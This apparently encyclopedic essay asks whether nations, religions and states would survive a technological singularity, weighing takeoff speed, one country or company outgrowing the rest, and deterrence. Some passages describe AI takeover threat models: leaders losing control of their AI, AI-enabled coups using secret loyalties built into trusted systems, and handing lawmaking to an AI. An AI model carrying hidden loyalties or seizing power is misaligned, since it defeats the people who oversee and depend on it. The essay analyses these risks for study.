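# Whether nations, religions and other groups would survive a technological singularity

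## The question and what would count as survival

A technological singularity is a period in which machine intelligence beyond the human level changes the world faster than people can foresee or follow. Writers on artificial intelligence have argued for decades about whether such a period will come and whether humanity would survive it. They have said much less about whether human groups would survive, including the roughly two hundred states, a larger and disputed number of nations, the religions, and smaller groups whose members favour one another over outsiders. The answer depends partly on facts about AI that nobody knows yet and partly on what counts as survival, which people can define in advance.

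Two quick answers are common. One is that a singularity would destroy everything humans have made, and that the nation state, being so recent, would disappear early. The other is that people always form nations and faiths and will keep doing so whatever machines they own.

Mark Lyall Grant, a former British ambassador to the United Nations, recalls in *Can the nation state survive?* (2018) asking American friends whether the United States would exist within its current borders in a hundred years. They all said yes, of course. He thought it "almost inconceivable" that it would. He was worried about the internet and multinational companies, not superhuman machines, but arguments about AI tend to go the same way. The newsletter writer Tomas Pueyo is at least as confident as Lyall Grant. His *The End of Nation-States* sets out to explain how today's nation states will fall, and opens in 2050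 with the US government in default and hospitals closing for lack of federal money.

Both answers rest on hasty inferences. Being unable to predict what comes after a singularity doesn't mean that nothing we know will survive it, though the first answer tends to assume so. The second assumes that because people form groups, they will keep the ones they have now. But people could be passionately attached to new nations after Poland and every other nation that existed in 2026 had disappeared.

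### Singularity, explosion, takeoff

Much of the vocabulary comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He argued for a sudden break by comparing humans with animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Minds that run such experiments faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans have left the animals, and they could also work on designing better minds.

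Vinge took two parts of this from earlier writers. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue, though Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that can outdo people at every intellectual task can design a better machine, which can design a better one still, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid growth in AI capability that happens because AI systems do the work of improving AI.

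Vinge defined the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded", and described science-fiction writers running into an opaque wall across the future. His definition is about the limits of forecasting, so it leaves open which groups would survive. He also gave rivalry between groups a large part in causing the singularity. He argued that even if every government feared superhuman machines, each step in automation brings such a large military and economic advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first.

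*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, quantifies Good's mechanism. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who would be needed to match it. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power available to run AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the efficiency with which models use it improves about tenfold, so the effective population of AI researchers grows about 25-fold a year. This growth hardly affects total research effort while the AI population is small. But if AI reaches parity with humans, at one unit of effort each, then a year later humans contribute about 1.04 units and AI 25, and the total rises from 2 to about 26. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue from this that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten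 years. Their conclusion depends on the trends continuing until parity and for some time afterward. They also expect the gains to be uneven, large in mathematics and computer science and smaller in fields such as drug development, where research has to wait for slow or expensive experiments.

Transformative AI is a weaker idea than the singularity. It means any AI that affects society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and those revolutions took generations. Such a technology could remake every economy and still leave parliaments and churches time to follow the changes. Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades. Vinge leaned towards a fast takeoff and wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first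 superhuman machine. The accelerated decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe is slow by this measure.

Even a slow takeoff would be fast for a legislature. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, complains that in the several years Congress can need to act, AI can go from an amusing toy to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the mismatch by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours. Thirty newly independent states form within a year as the colonial empires dissolve, and the United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all appear in under eight months. Fast change in that century created groups as well as breaking them up. Takeoff speed also affects who ends up with power,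 since a short takeoff gives rivals less time to catch up.

At the end of 2026 AI is advancing very fast, and people openly disagree about whether a singularity is near. The clearest recent sign of this pace comes from mathematics. In August Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, though it improved a related result. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof that he had developed with Claude. According to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its library certified the proof of the classical hypothesis a day later; it runs to about 17 million lines, and no human yet fully understands it. TechRadar's *Claude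 may have cracked a $1 million math problem* advised against calling it a confirmed solution yet. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that superintelligence "is arriving", and that models still lack know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation, as TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to slow AI development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists among his proposals a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successor. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, whom Common Dreams quoted in November, sees no risk that superintelligence is coming but a serious risk from the people who control the software. The Riemann proof makes her first claim harder to hold, though mathematics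 suits machines unusually well because another machine can check every step, and nobody has a comparable way to check whether a government is good.

### States, nations, religions and loyalties

A state is an organisation that makes and enforces the rules in a territory. A nation is a large group whose members see themselves as one people, whether or not they have a state. The Kurds are a nation but have no state of their own, while Vatican City is a state without a nation. A nation state is a state that claims the right to rule because it represents a nation. Nearly every government makes that claim now, but few did before the French Revolution. A religion is a tradition of belief and practice about what is sacred or ultimate, together with the people who keep it up. Group loyalty is readiness to favour members of one's own group and make sacrifices for it, and people feel it towards regiments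 and football clubs as well as nations.

Arguments about the future often treat states and nations as the same thing. Farsight's *Who Runs the World?*, an essay in a Danish futures magazine, traces nation states to the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, describes them as "relatively recent, imagined, and perhaps temporary", and asks what technology may do to them. But Westphalia conventionally marks the start of the sovereign state, and the princes who made that peace mostly had no thought of representing a people. The word "imagined" goes back to the historian Benedict Anderson, who meant that the members of even a small nation will never meet most of the others and still feel that they belong together. This does not make nations flimsy, just as a banknote can buy bread even though its value depends on people treating it as valuable.

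The essay makes a stronger argument about the security and services that states promise. If companies or local groups can supply those instead, people have one less reason to keep a state. But if the Danish state became less useful, that would give us little reason to expect Danes to stop thinking of themselves as Danes.

### Five things that can survive separately

To ask whether a group has survived is to ask about at least five things:

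- Its name and legal form. Does something still exist under that name which courts, treaties or other bodies recognise as the same thing?
- Its effective power. Can it make its decisions stick when somebody resists?
- Its function. Does the group still do the work for which people relied on it? If somebody else now does that work, the work has outlived the group.
- Its membership. Do people still belong to it by rules that the group itself accepts, such as birth, baptism or naturalisation? Over a century every individual member dies, so this is always a matter of succession.
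- Its members' attachment. Do they still feel that they belong, and will they pay anything for it?

In ordinary politics, a state's name and legal form can be separated from its function and power. Technoccult's *Renegade Futurist Roundtable* (2009) quotes the military writer John Robb, who predicts that nation states will turn into "hollow states", which keep the leaders, the bureaucracy and the seats in international organisations but have lost legitimacy, services and control. In Robb's forecast, the name and legal form last, while corporations or organised crime take over the function and much of the power. Farsight's essay takes a present-day example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who points to Hezbollah, which has run schools, hospitals and an army inside Lebanon independently of the Lebanese government.

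Historical cases let us test survival over longer periods. The table lists verdicts for four real cases and two invented ones. Several entries are arguable, and the arguments follow the table.

| Case | Name and legal form | Effective power | Function | Membership | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 1795–1918 | Lost, with partial returns | Mostly lost | Three empires governed instead | Kept | Kept by some, then spread |
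| The papacy after 1870 | Kept | Lost over territory, kept over the Church | Religious work kept, civil government lost | Kept | Kept |
| The Japanese imperial house under the shoguns | Kept | Lost, except for brief spells | Ritual kept, government lost | Kept, by descent | Hard to know |
| The European guilds | Mostly lost | Lost | Passed to others | Mostly lost | Faded |
| A country whose laws an AI makes | Kept | Passes to the AI | Kept, perhaps improved | Kept | Open |
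| A religion with mostly artificial members | Kept | Kept | Kept | Transformed | Depends on the new members |

Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the last of Poland in 1795, and two years later they agreed in a secret article to drop the name of the Kingdom of Poland for good. A kingdom of that name returned in 1815, with the Russian tsar as its king, but it lost most of its self-government after a failed rising in 1830–31. By the legal test, Poland was gone for most of the 123 years to 1918, but there were still Poles, and they set up a state that year.

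Attachment to the Polish nation spread most widely during the years when Poland had no state. In 1795 the people who thought of themselves as the Polish nation were largely nobles. In 1846, when some of the gentry in Austrian Galicia tried to rise for Poland, Polish-speaking peasants killed about a thousand people from the manors. Two generations later, many peasants considered themselves Poles. This is good evidence that people can be attached to a nation without a government to support it. It is weaker evidence that nations in general come back, because Poland is famous for having done so. By contrast, the Allies abolished Prussia in 1947, and hardly anyone has since wanted it restored.

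The papacy shows why "effective power" is unclear unless we specify over whom and in what matters. Italian troops took Rome in September 1870 and ended a papal state that had lasted for more than a thousand years. For the next 59 years the popes refused to accept the loss and stayed inside the Vatican. But two months before Rome fell, a council of bishops had declared the pope infallible when he formally defines doctrine, and his control over the Church grew in the decades that followed. Governments kept sending him ambassadors, and in 1885 Bismarck asked Leo XIII to mediate between Germany and Spain in a dispute over some Pacific islands. A state that lost its army to some future world authority but kept its schools and courts would likewise have power in some matters and not in others.

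Japan's emperors show that a title can last for centuries without power. From 1192 until 1868, with short interruptions, military rulers governed the country or fought over it, and the emperor did little more than perform rites and confer titles. When one emperor died in 1500, the court needed about six weeks to find money for the funeral. Yet no shogun abolished the throne. The shogun's own title came from the emperor, so the office was useful to him, and the rebels who overthrew the last shogun acted in the emperor's name. An institution without power may survive because someone powerful finds it useful, and it can regain power later. Many ordinary farmers probably gave the emperor little thought in those centuries, though their feelings are much harder to establish.

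The guilds are a contrasting case. For centuries these associations of craftsmen and merchants decided who could practise a trade in a town, trained apprentices, set standards and looked after members' widows. France abolished its guilds in 1791, and most of Europe followed over the next eighty years. Factories, technical schools, inspectors and insurers took over their work, though economic historians still argue over how well the guilds had done it. In London the names survive. The Goldsmiths' Company still tests and marks precious metal, but many other companies now consist largely of people with no connection to the trade they are named after. Members had cared about their guild in large part because it gave them a privilege, and once they lost it, little was left to hold them together, whereas the Poles had a language, a church and a grievance.

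### Two cases that have not happened

Suppose a country hands lawmaking to an AI system that its citizens cannot overrule. Its borders, passports, flag and anthem stay the same. Citizens still pay taxes and receive pensions, more reliably than before. Has the country survived?

By the definition above, the state still exists, because something makes and enforces rules in the territory. The citizens have lost their power, but French peasants could not overrule Louis XIV either, and France was still a country. Losing popular control is therefore not enough to end a country. Some people think the occupation of Poland is a closer parallel, because its rulers also came from outside the nation. Which comparison fits depends on the AI's relationship to the country. If the citizens built it to carry out their own constitution, and it would govern another nation differently, it resembles a very entrenched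 monarch. If one system writes the laws of twenty countries according to its own aims, they are separate countries in name only.

This case is already part of political debate. In a November statement, Wang rejected a "handover of society" to AI. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also opposes a handover in *AI #197*, but he expects very strong forces to push towards one and thinks that opponents have no good alternative plan once a superintelligence exists. Such a handover would transfer effective power, and it could happen even if every country kept its name.

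Suppose a religion's rules let it admit artificial minds, and after some years it has ten million human members and a billion artificial ones, with its scriptures and rites unchanged. A change in who belongs does not by itself end a religion. Christianity began among Jews and within a few generations was mostly gentile. By the Pew Research Center's estimate, about two thirds of Christians lived in Europe in 1910, and about a quarter did a century later. In both cases, though, newcomers arrived one at a time, by birth or persuasion. A computer owner could add a million artificial believers in an afternoon, which would make a head count nearly worthless as a sign of the religion's health. Whether the religion has grown at all also depends on whether the artificial members believe anything, because if they only produce the right words, it still has ten million members.

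### What the two quick answers are about

Much of the disagreement between the quick answers disappears once the five senses of survival are separated. Lyall Grant asked his friends about current borders, which belong to the legal form of a state, but they may well have thought he was asking about America. Both sides could be right. When Poland's borders moved some two hundred kilometres west in 1945, Poles did not conclude that Poland had ended. In Pueyo's scene of a defaulting government and closed hospitals, the state loses its function and, with it, its power. People who say that nations will always exist usually mean attachment to them, and often only the general human capacity for such attachment.

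The two sides can still disagree about whether people stay attached to a group that has permanently lost its power and its work. Poland's history suggests that attachment can last, though the history of the guilds suggests that it does not always. In both cases people still needed their neighbours in order to eat, and AI might remove that need.

### Extinction and the length of time

If AI kills everyone, no nation, religion or other group survives. Vinge lists physical extinction among the possible outcomes, and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams. Vinge also repeats a remark by the engineer Eric Drexler that governments with powerful enough technology might decide they no longer need citizens. An automated ministry could then go on issuing decrees in the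 name of a country where nobody lives. The country would keep its name and a kind of power, but it would make little sense to say that the nation had survived. So the question is worth asking only if we assume that people, or descendants of people, remain. Descendants may include altered humans and emulations, which are working copies of particular human brains run on computers.

The answer also depends on the time span. Over a decade or two, membership and attachment are nearly safe, because human generations would not turn over faster even if technology advanced ten times faster. Most people who called themselves Poles or Muslims before a takeoff would still be alive to do so afterward. Power and function do not have this protection, and a government can lose them in a year. Over a century or more, the whole population is replaced, unless medicine has extended lifespans enough to prevent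 it, and attachment lasts only if each generation picks it up from the one before.

To survive for millions of years, a group would need a far lower yearly risk of ending than it needs to survive for decades. If the risk is a constant one in a thousand each year, the group's chance of lasting *T* years is 0.999 to the power *T*. That gives 95% for fifty years, 37% for a thousand, and about one in 10 to the power 435 for a million. Even odds over a million years would require a yearly risk below one in a million, and no state, nation or religion has existed long enough to show that such a low risk is possible. Anyone who expects France to exist in a million years, and not just in 2076, must therefore think that something, perhaps AI itself, will push the risk almost to zero and hold it there.

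## How takeoff speed affects who holds power

Some writers on AI expect a fast takeoff to leave nearly every state as helpless as Poland was in 1795, facing a single power that they could not resist even if they all joined forces. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the dominance doctrine. It predicts that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals together. The argument has four premises:

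1. AI capability grows so fast that a short lead in time becomes a very large lead in ability.
2. Rivals can't copy, steal, buy or sabotage their way level before it is too late.
3. The leader can turn its lead into the power to disable its rivals, including those with nuclear weapons.
4. The leader uses that power.

The conclusion needs all four premises. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the conclusion only a 24% chance. The argument also assumes that the leading country controls its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that hurried development makes losing control more likely. If the leading country lost control, the AI would hold the power, and that country would be no more independent than the others.

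### What a six-month lead is worth

If AI capability doubles every *T* months and a rival follows the same path *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*).

| Doubling time | One-month lead | Six-month lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 4 months | 1.2 | 2.8 | 64 |
| 1 month | 2 | 64 | About 17 million |

If growth also speeds up, the gap in capability widens even if the rival stays the same number of months behind. In some simple growth models, capability rises towards infinity on a particular date. If the leader is *R* months from that date and the rival is *L* months behind the leader, the leader is (*R* + *L*)/*R* times as capable. A six-month lead therefore makes the leader 1.5 times as capable a year before the date, 7 times a month before, and about 27 times a week before. Real capability can't become infinite, so growth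 has to slow at some point, but the rival could be in serious trouble by then.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used this reasoning when he wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion (quoted by Amadori and colleagues). AI might advance from roughly human level to well beyond it in a few months.

The best objection is that improvement gets harder as it goes on. *Lossy self-improvement*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that although models will become central to building their successors, friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Adding more computers and AI agents to a problem produces more repetition and waste. If that is right, *T* lengthens as the easy gains run out, and a six-month lead is worth less each year.

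### Copying, stealing and buying

A rival doesn't have to repeat the leader's research if it can get the results. It can read what the leader publishes and hire the leader's staff. It can also train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, a technique called distillation, or steal the weights of the leader's model, which are the numbers it learned in training. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are at about level two or three, and quick fixes are very unlikely to get them to level four or five.

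Stealing the leader's technology would help a rival less in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. Spies inside the Manhattan Project passed its plutonium bomb design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in August 1949, four years after the first American test. That was soon enough only because weapons took years to improve. If AI capability doubled every month and a thief needed three months to put a stolen model to work, the thief would still be eight times behind. The thief would also need the computers to run it. A country with a tenth of the leader's chips can run only a tenth as many copies of the stolen model, so it would do less research with it and fall behind again.

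Security might also improve once AI does most of the research, since fewer people would know secrets worth stealing. Much depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in computer security, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat as unknown.

### From capability to power over rivals

A factor of 64 in capability does not mean 64 times the military power, partly because capability has no natural unit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results. By the paper's figures, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. On this exponential scale, that makes it nearly nine million times as capable. Yet Anthropic's engineers have reported only a fourfold gain in productivity from using AI, and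 Cunningham and colleagues think even that is very likely too high.

Armies also need things that take time to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who judge from earlier general-purpose technologies that countries are unlikely to turn AI quickly into military dominance. In the near term, slow progress in robotics limits how fast AI can fill a country with drones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the lead needed for dominance may be large. If AI improves in many small steps, a country at the thirtieth step might be able to dominate one at the fifteenth but not one at the twenty-ninth.

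*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares a country with the only superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Cortés had steel, guns and horses, but he also had tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fighting beside him, and smallpox had killed many of the defenders before the final siege. The conquest is therefore poor evidence that better technology is enough by itself, though a country leading in AI might also find allies and might be able to make diseases.

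Nuclear weapons are the hardest defense for a leader in AI to overcome, because a country that could still destroy a few enemy cities after losing a war may be able to deter the attack. Suppose a country has twenty hidden missile launchers and the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one, independently. The chance of destroying all twenty is 12%. Even at 99% each, it is only 82%, which leaves nearly one chance in five that a launcher survives to retaliate. The attacker therefore needs a near-perfect chance of destroying each launcher, or a way to disable them all together, perhaps by hacking the system that sends the order to fire.

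In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) set out both sides of the debate over whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Some analysts fear that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers or run a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could defeat such methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues say that people guessing what a superintelligence could do might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a good reason not to rule out such an attack, though it doesn't show that one is likely. Engineers can at least examine Fearon's countermeasures now, and a nuclear state that took the threat seriously could start on them before a takeoff.

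### Whether the leader would use its power

A leader that expects a rival to catch up in six months has a strong motive to act before then, even if it hates no one. It may prefer not to share control of the world, or fear what the rival would do with the same power.

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs for four years and never used them to disarm the Soviet Union, although some influential people urged a preventive war. This was real restraint, but the country also had practical reasons not to attack. As late as 1948 it had only about fifty bombs, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. Nobody has yet held an overwhelming advantage that they could use with little risk or loss.

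*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a leading country could convince others that it won't abuse its position. It considers measures including institutional rules on who may use powerful AI and writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave. Such promises would have to remain believable even after the leader became strong enough to break them without being punished.

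The leader might also use its power sparingly. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States, once it is clearly winning, should offer China and others a deal. They would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for a share of its peaceful benefits and a guarantee of non-interference. China would keep its borders, government and laws, but it could no longer decide whether to build superintelligence, and it would depend on the United States to keep the bargain. Its independence would be a matter of degree, as the papacy's was after 1870.

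### The argument about speed since 2008

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that one project might build a self-improving AI and pull far ahead of everyone else in weeks or even hours. He drew an analogy to human evolution, noting that human brains are a few times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same layout, yet only humans went to the Moon. He argued that a modest change in a machine's design might also have enormous effects.

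Hanson replied that ability mostly consists of many small improvements, which different people make and then trade or copy. Farming and industry had each made the economy grow much faster without one village or one factory taking over the world. He still expected the next such transition, probably through emulations, to make the world economy double in weeks or months. He and Yudkowsky could therefore agree on a very short doubling time and disagree about who would hold power, because Hanson expected improvements to spread and Yudkowsky expected them to stay inside one project.

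Developments since then have partly supported both Hanson and Yudkowsky. The best models came from vast training runs at several competing companies, which fits Hanson's view better than the idea of a lone project. But general methods that learn from raw text have outperformed systems built from separate pieces of expert knowledge, as Yudkowsky's emphasis on design would suggest.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the best-known case for a slow takeoff in 2018. He defined it as one in which the world economy completes a doubling over four years before it first completes a doubling over one. Even this "slow" takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown for long. He argued mainly that people will build slightly worse versions of a powerful AI first, and that these will already be good enough to transform the economy.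 Anyone who later tried to take over the world would therefore face opponents with nearly the same tools.

Tom Davidson, now at Forethought, later estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His median was 2.9 years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years, according to *The AI explosion might never happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong. On that range, the transition could fit within a single electoral term or last through several changes of government.

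### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country could also become dominant without going to war or breaking a treaty, by growing so rich that the others no longer mattered. Davidson considers this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He deliberately leaves out military intervention by the other countries, though they might well try it.

Davidson assumes that AI and robots can do all mental and physical work. An economy can then spend its output on more AI and robots, which produce more output, and so on. He models this with the equation *Y* = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y* is output, *Y*₀ its starting level, *t* time and *k* a constant. In this model, an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. If the leader starts with 60% of world output and doesn't trade, its share reaches 67% after its own economy has doubled once, 83% after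 three doublings and 97% after six. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

Trade raises the share of world output that a leading country needs to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the countries producing the other three quarters traded with one another, they would outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold in the industrial revolution. If US output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, its share would rise from 25% to a little over 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

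But no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and factories in Taiwan. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third, but a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterward. If its economy were doubling every year or faster, it could recover quickly, or threaten to end trade to get better terms.

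The objection that worries Davidson most is diffusion, the spread of technology from its inventors to others. China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting what richer countries had already worked out. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. If an American AI told workers in a German factory how to build better robots, the robots would be in Germany, where the German government could tax them. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion, and he doesn't know whether it would make that effort.

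Official talk of winning the AI race doesn't settle whether a leading country would keep the technology to itself, because a government can want to win and also want its companies to sell to the whole world. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) quotes President Trump saying of the race that "America is going to win it", and takes its title from the historians' name for the gap that opened between industrial Europe and China.

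The LessWrong replies to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* mostly dispute that others could copy the leader in time. One commenter argues that human engineers won't be able to understand many products of superintelligent design or reproduce how they were made, and that the rest would be obsolete by the time engineers had worked them out. Davidson answers that other countries would have powerful AI of their own, or could buy it, and would catch up once the rapid improvement in software slowed. The commenter agrees that they would catch up if left alone, but expects the leader to use its months of superiority to slow them down.

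Both arguments could be right about the cases they address. German engineers without comparable AI could copy only at human speed, more slowly than the leading country's AI would advance the technology. If their AI were as good as the inventor's, copying should speed up about as much as inventing, and they would start with a finished product to examine. The disagreement is about how long only one country would have superintelligence.

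Davidson adds that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by expanding into space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead would keep its advantage after others caught up in technology.

If this happened, the outgrown countries might survive, with the same flags, courts and passports, and their citizens could be far richer than before. But the countries would have about as much say in world affairs as Liechtenstein has now, and would keep their territory for as long as the leader saw no reason to take it.

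### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries that see a rival nearing a decisive advantage may try to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this could produce a stable balance, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In that balance, no country would make a bid for superintelligence, because each would expect the others to wreck the project, first with covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider this threat cheaper and more reliable than an all-out race.

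Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that deterrence could work for long. Chips and algorithms will keep improving even if data centres are bombed, so developers will eventually be able to go beyond today's frontier without enormous data centres. They could also spread the work over many sites. A large project may use its own AI to repair weaknesses in its software, so cyberattacks could fail and leave bombing as the only option. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think that deterrence might gain some time, and that it deserves more attention if there is good evidence that a catastrophe or a decisive advantage is near.

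The threat also has to be credible. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, but easier if the rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. An AI race would also raise the risk of war over Taiwan, where a large share of the world's advanced chips is made.

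This deterrence plan would be hardest to carry out in a fast takeoff. A government has to notice that a rival's software is improving rapidly, become convinced that the evidence is sound and decide to act, all before the rival can defend itself. It might manage that in a year but is very unlikely to in three weeks. If deterrence worked, it would help preserve a multipolar world, one with several independent powers. Small countries could not carry out such threats themselves and would depend on a balance of power that others maintained, as Belgium did in the nineteenth century.

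### A state, a company or a small group

Most of the organisations building the most capable AI are companies, though writers often speak of "the US" or "China" winning. Any of these organisations might stop obeying the government it answers to now.

If a state won and remained answerable to its citizens, its nation would keep its institutions and gain enormous power over others. Everyone else's independence would depend on that nation's goodwill, or on what a world authority it directed would allow.

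Davidson thinks it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by buying most of the chips, and then more physical capital (such as factories, machines and buildings) than everyone else combined, who have about $400 trillion worth. A company that started with $1 trillion and had machines that reproduced themselves every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson at first expected doubling to take about a year once AI had matched humans. In the LessWrong discussion, he accepted that the relevant machines would come later, after AI had improved much further. He said perhaps the most plausible case was a company with a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and a doubling time that starts at a month and gets shorter. If the doubling time stayed at a month, the company would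 have only $16 trillion after six months. To pass $400 trillion by then, it would have to double its capital every 17 days on average.

The East India Company ruled a great many people in India. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's revenues, and for decades it governed while keeping up the appearance of Mughal authority. Parliament gradually took control of the company, and in 1858 the Crown took over its territories. Britain could do this because the company depended on British law and soldiers. A company with AI workers and automated weapons might not depend on its home country in this way. The country could then become what John Robb calls a hollow state, with a working parliament that has no power over the country's largest company.

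The company might also gain power legally. One LessWrong commenter imagines a national project that pools every American company's computers to beat China, with fine print that puts the leading company in charge. Control would pass to a few people in the US while voters saw the project as a national effort against China.

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar study that danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing a country now takes the help of many people, who can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners ordered troops into Moscow, but commanders would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. The paper describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others trust. Or a small group could have sole access to AI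 that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

After such a coup the nation would still have its name and territory, and probably its members' attachment. Like Poland, it would have lost control of its own affairs, but to people who spoke its language. The rulers might even encourage patriotism, since doing so would take little effort. Another LessWrong commenter wonders why they would bother. If a few people owned nearly everything and did not need the population, they might share it only with a smaller group, and the rest of their countrymen would gain nothing from their nation's victory.

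A coup would also help its leaders dominate other countries, because a small group with obedient AI could order a block on diffusion even if this made their own country poorer. A democracy might refuse to accept that loss, and its companies would lobby against the attempt.

### How fast and how far ahead in 2026

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In 2025, Amadori and colleagues gave a doubling time of seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, and the UK's AI Security Institute later found a little over four months on a stricter version of the measure. If the length doubles every four months, a six-month lead means having models that can complete tasks 2.8 times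 as long. METR now considers its results for the longest tasks unreliable, because its tests are no longer hard enough for the best models.

The American lead over China has at times been very small. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises the assumption that a lead in AI will last, reports that the best US model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. By September 2026 there was a visible gap again, at least between the best American models and those that anyone can download. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, while the Chinese company Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which it placed ahead of the other leading open models. A gap in points doesn't translate directly into a lead in months, and the real lead can be longer than the published one because companies hold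 back some of their best models.

To find out whether progress is about to speed up by itself, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better AI improves AI research enough to keep growth accelerating with no extra people or computers. They multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

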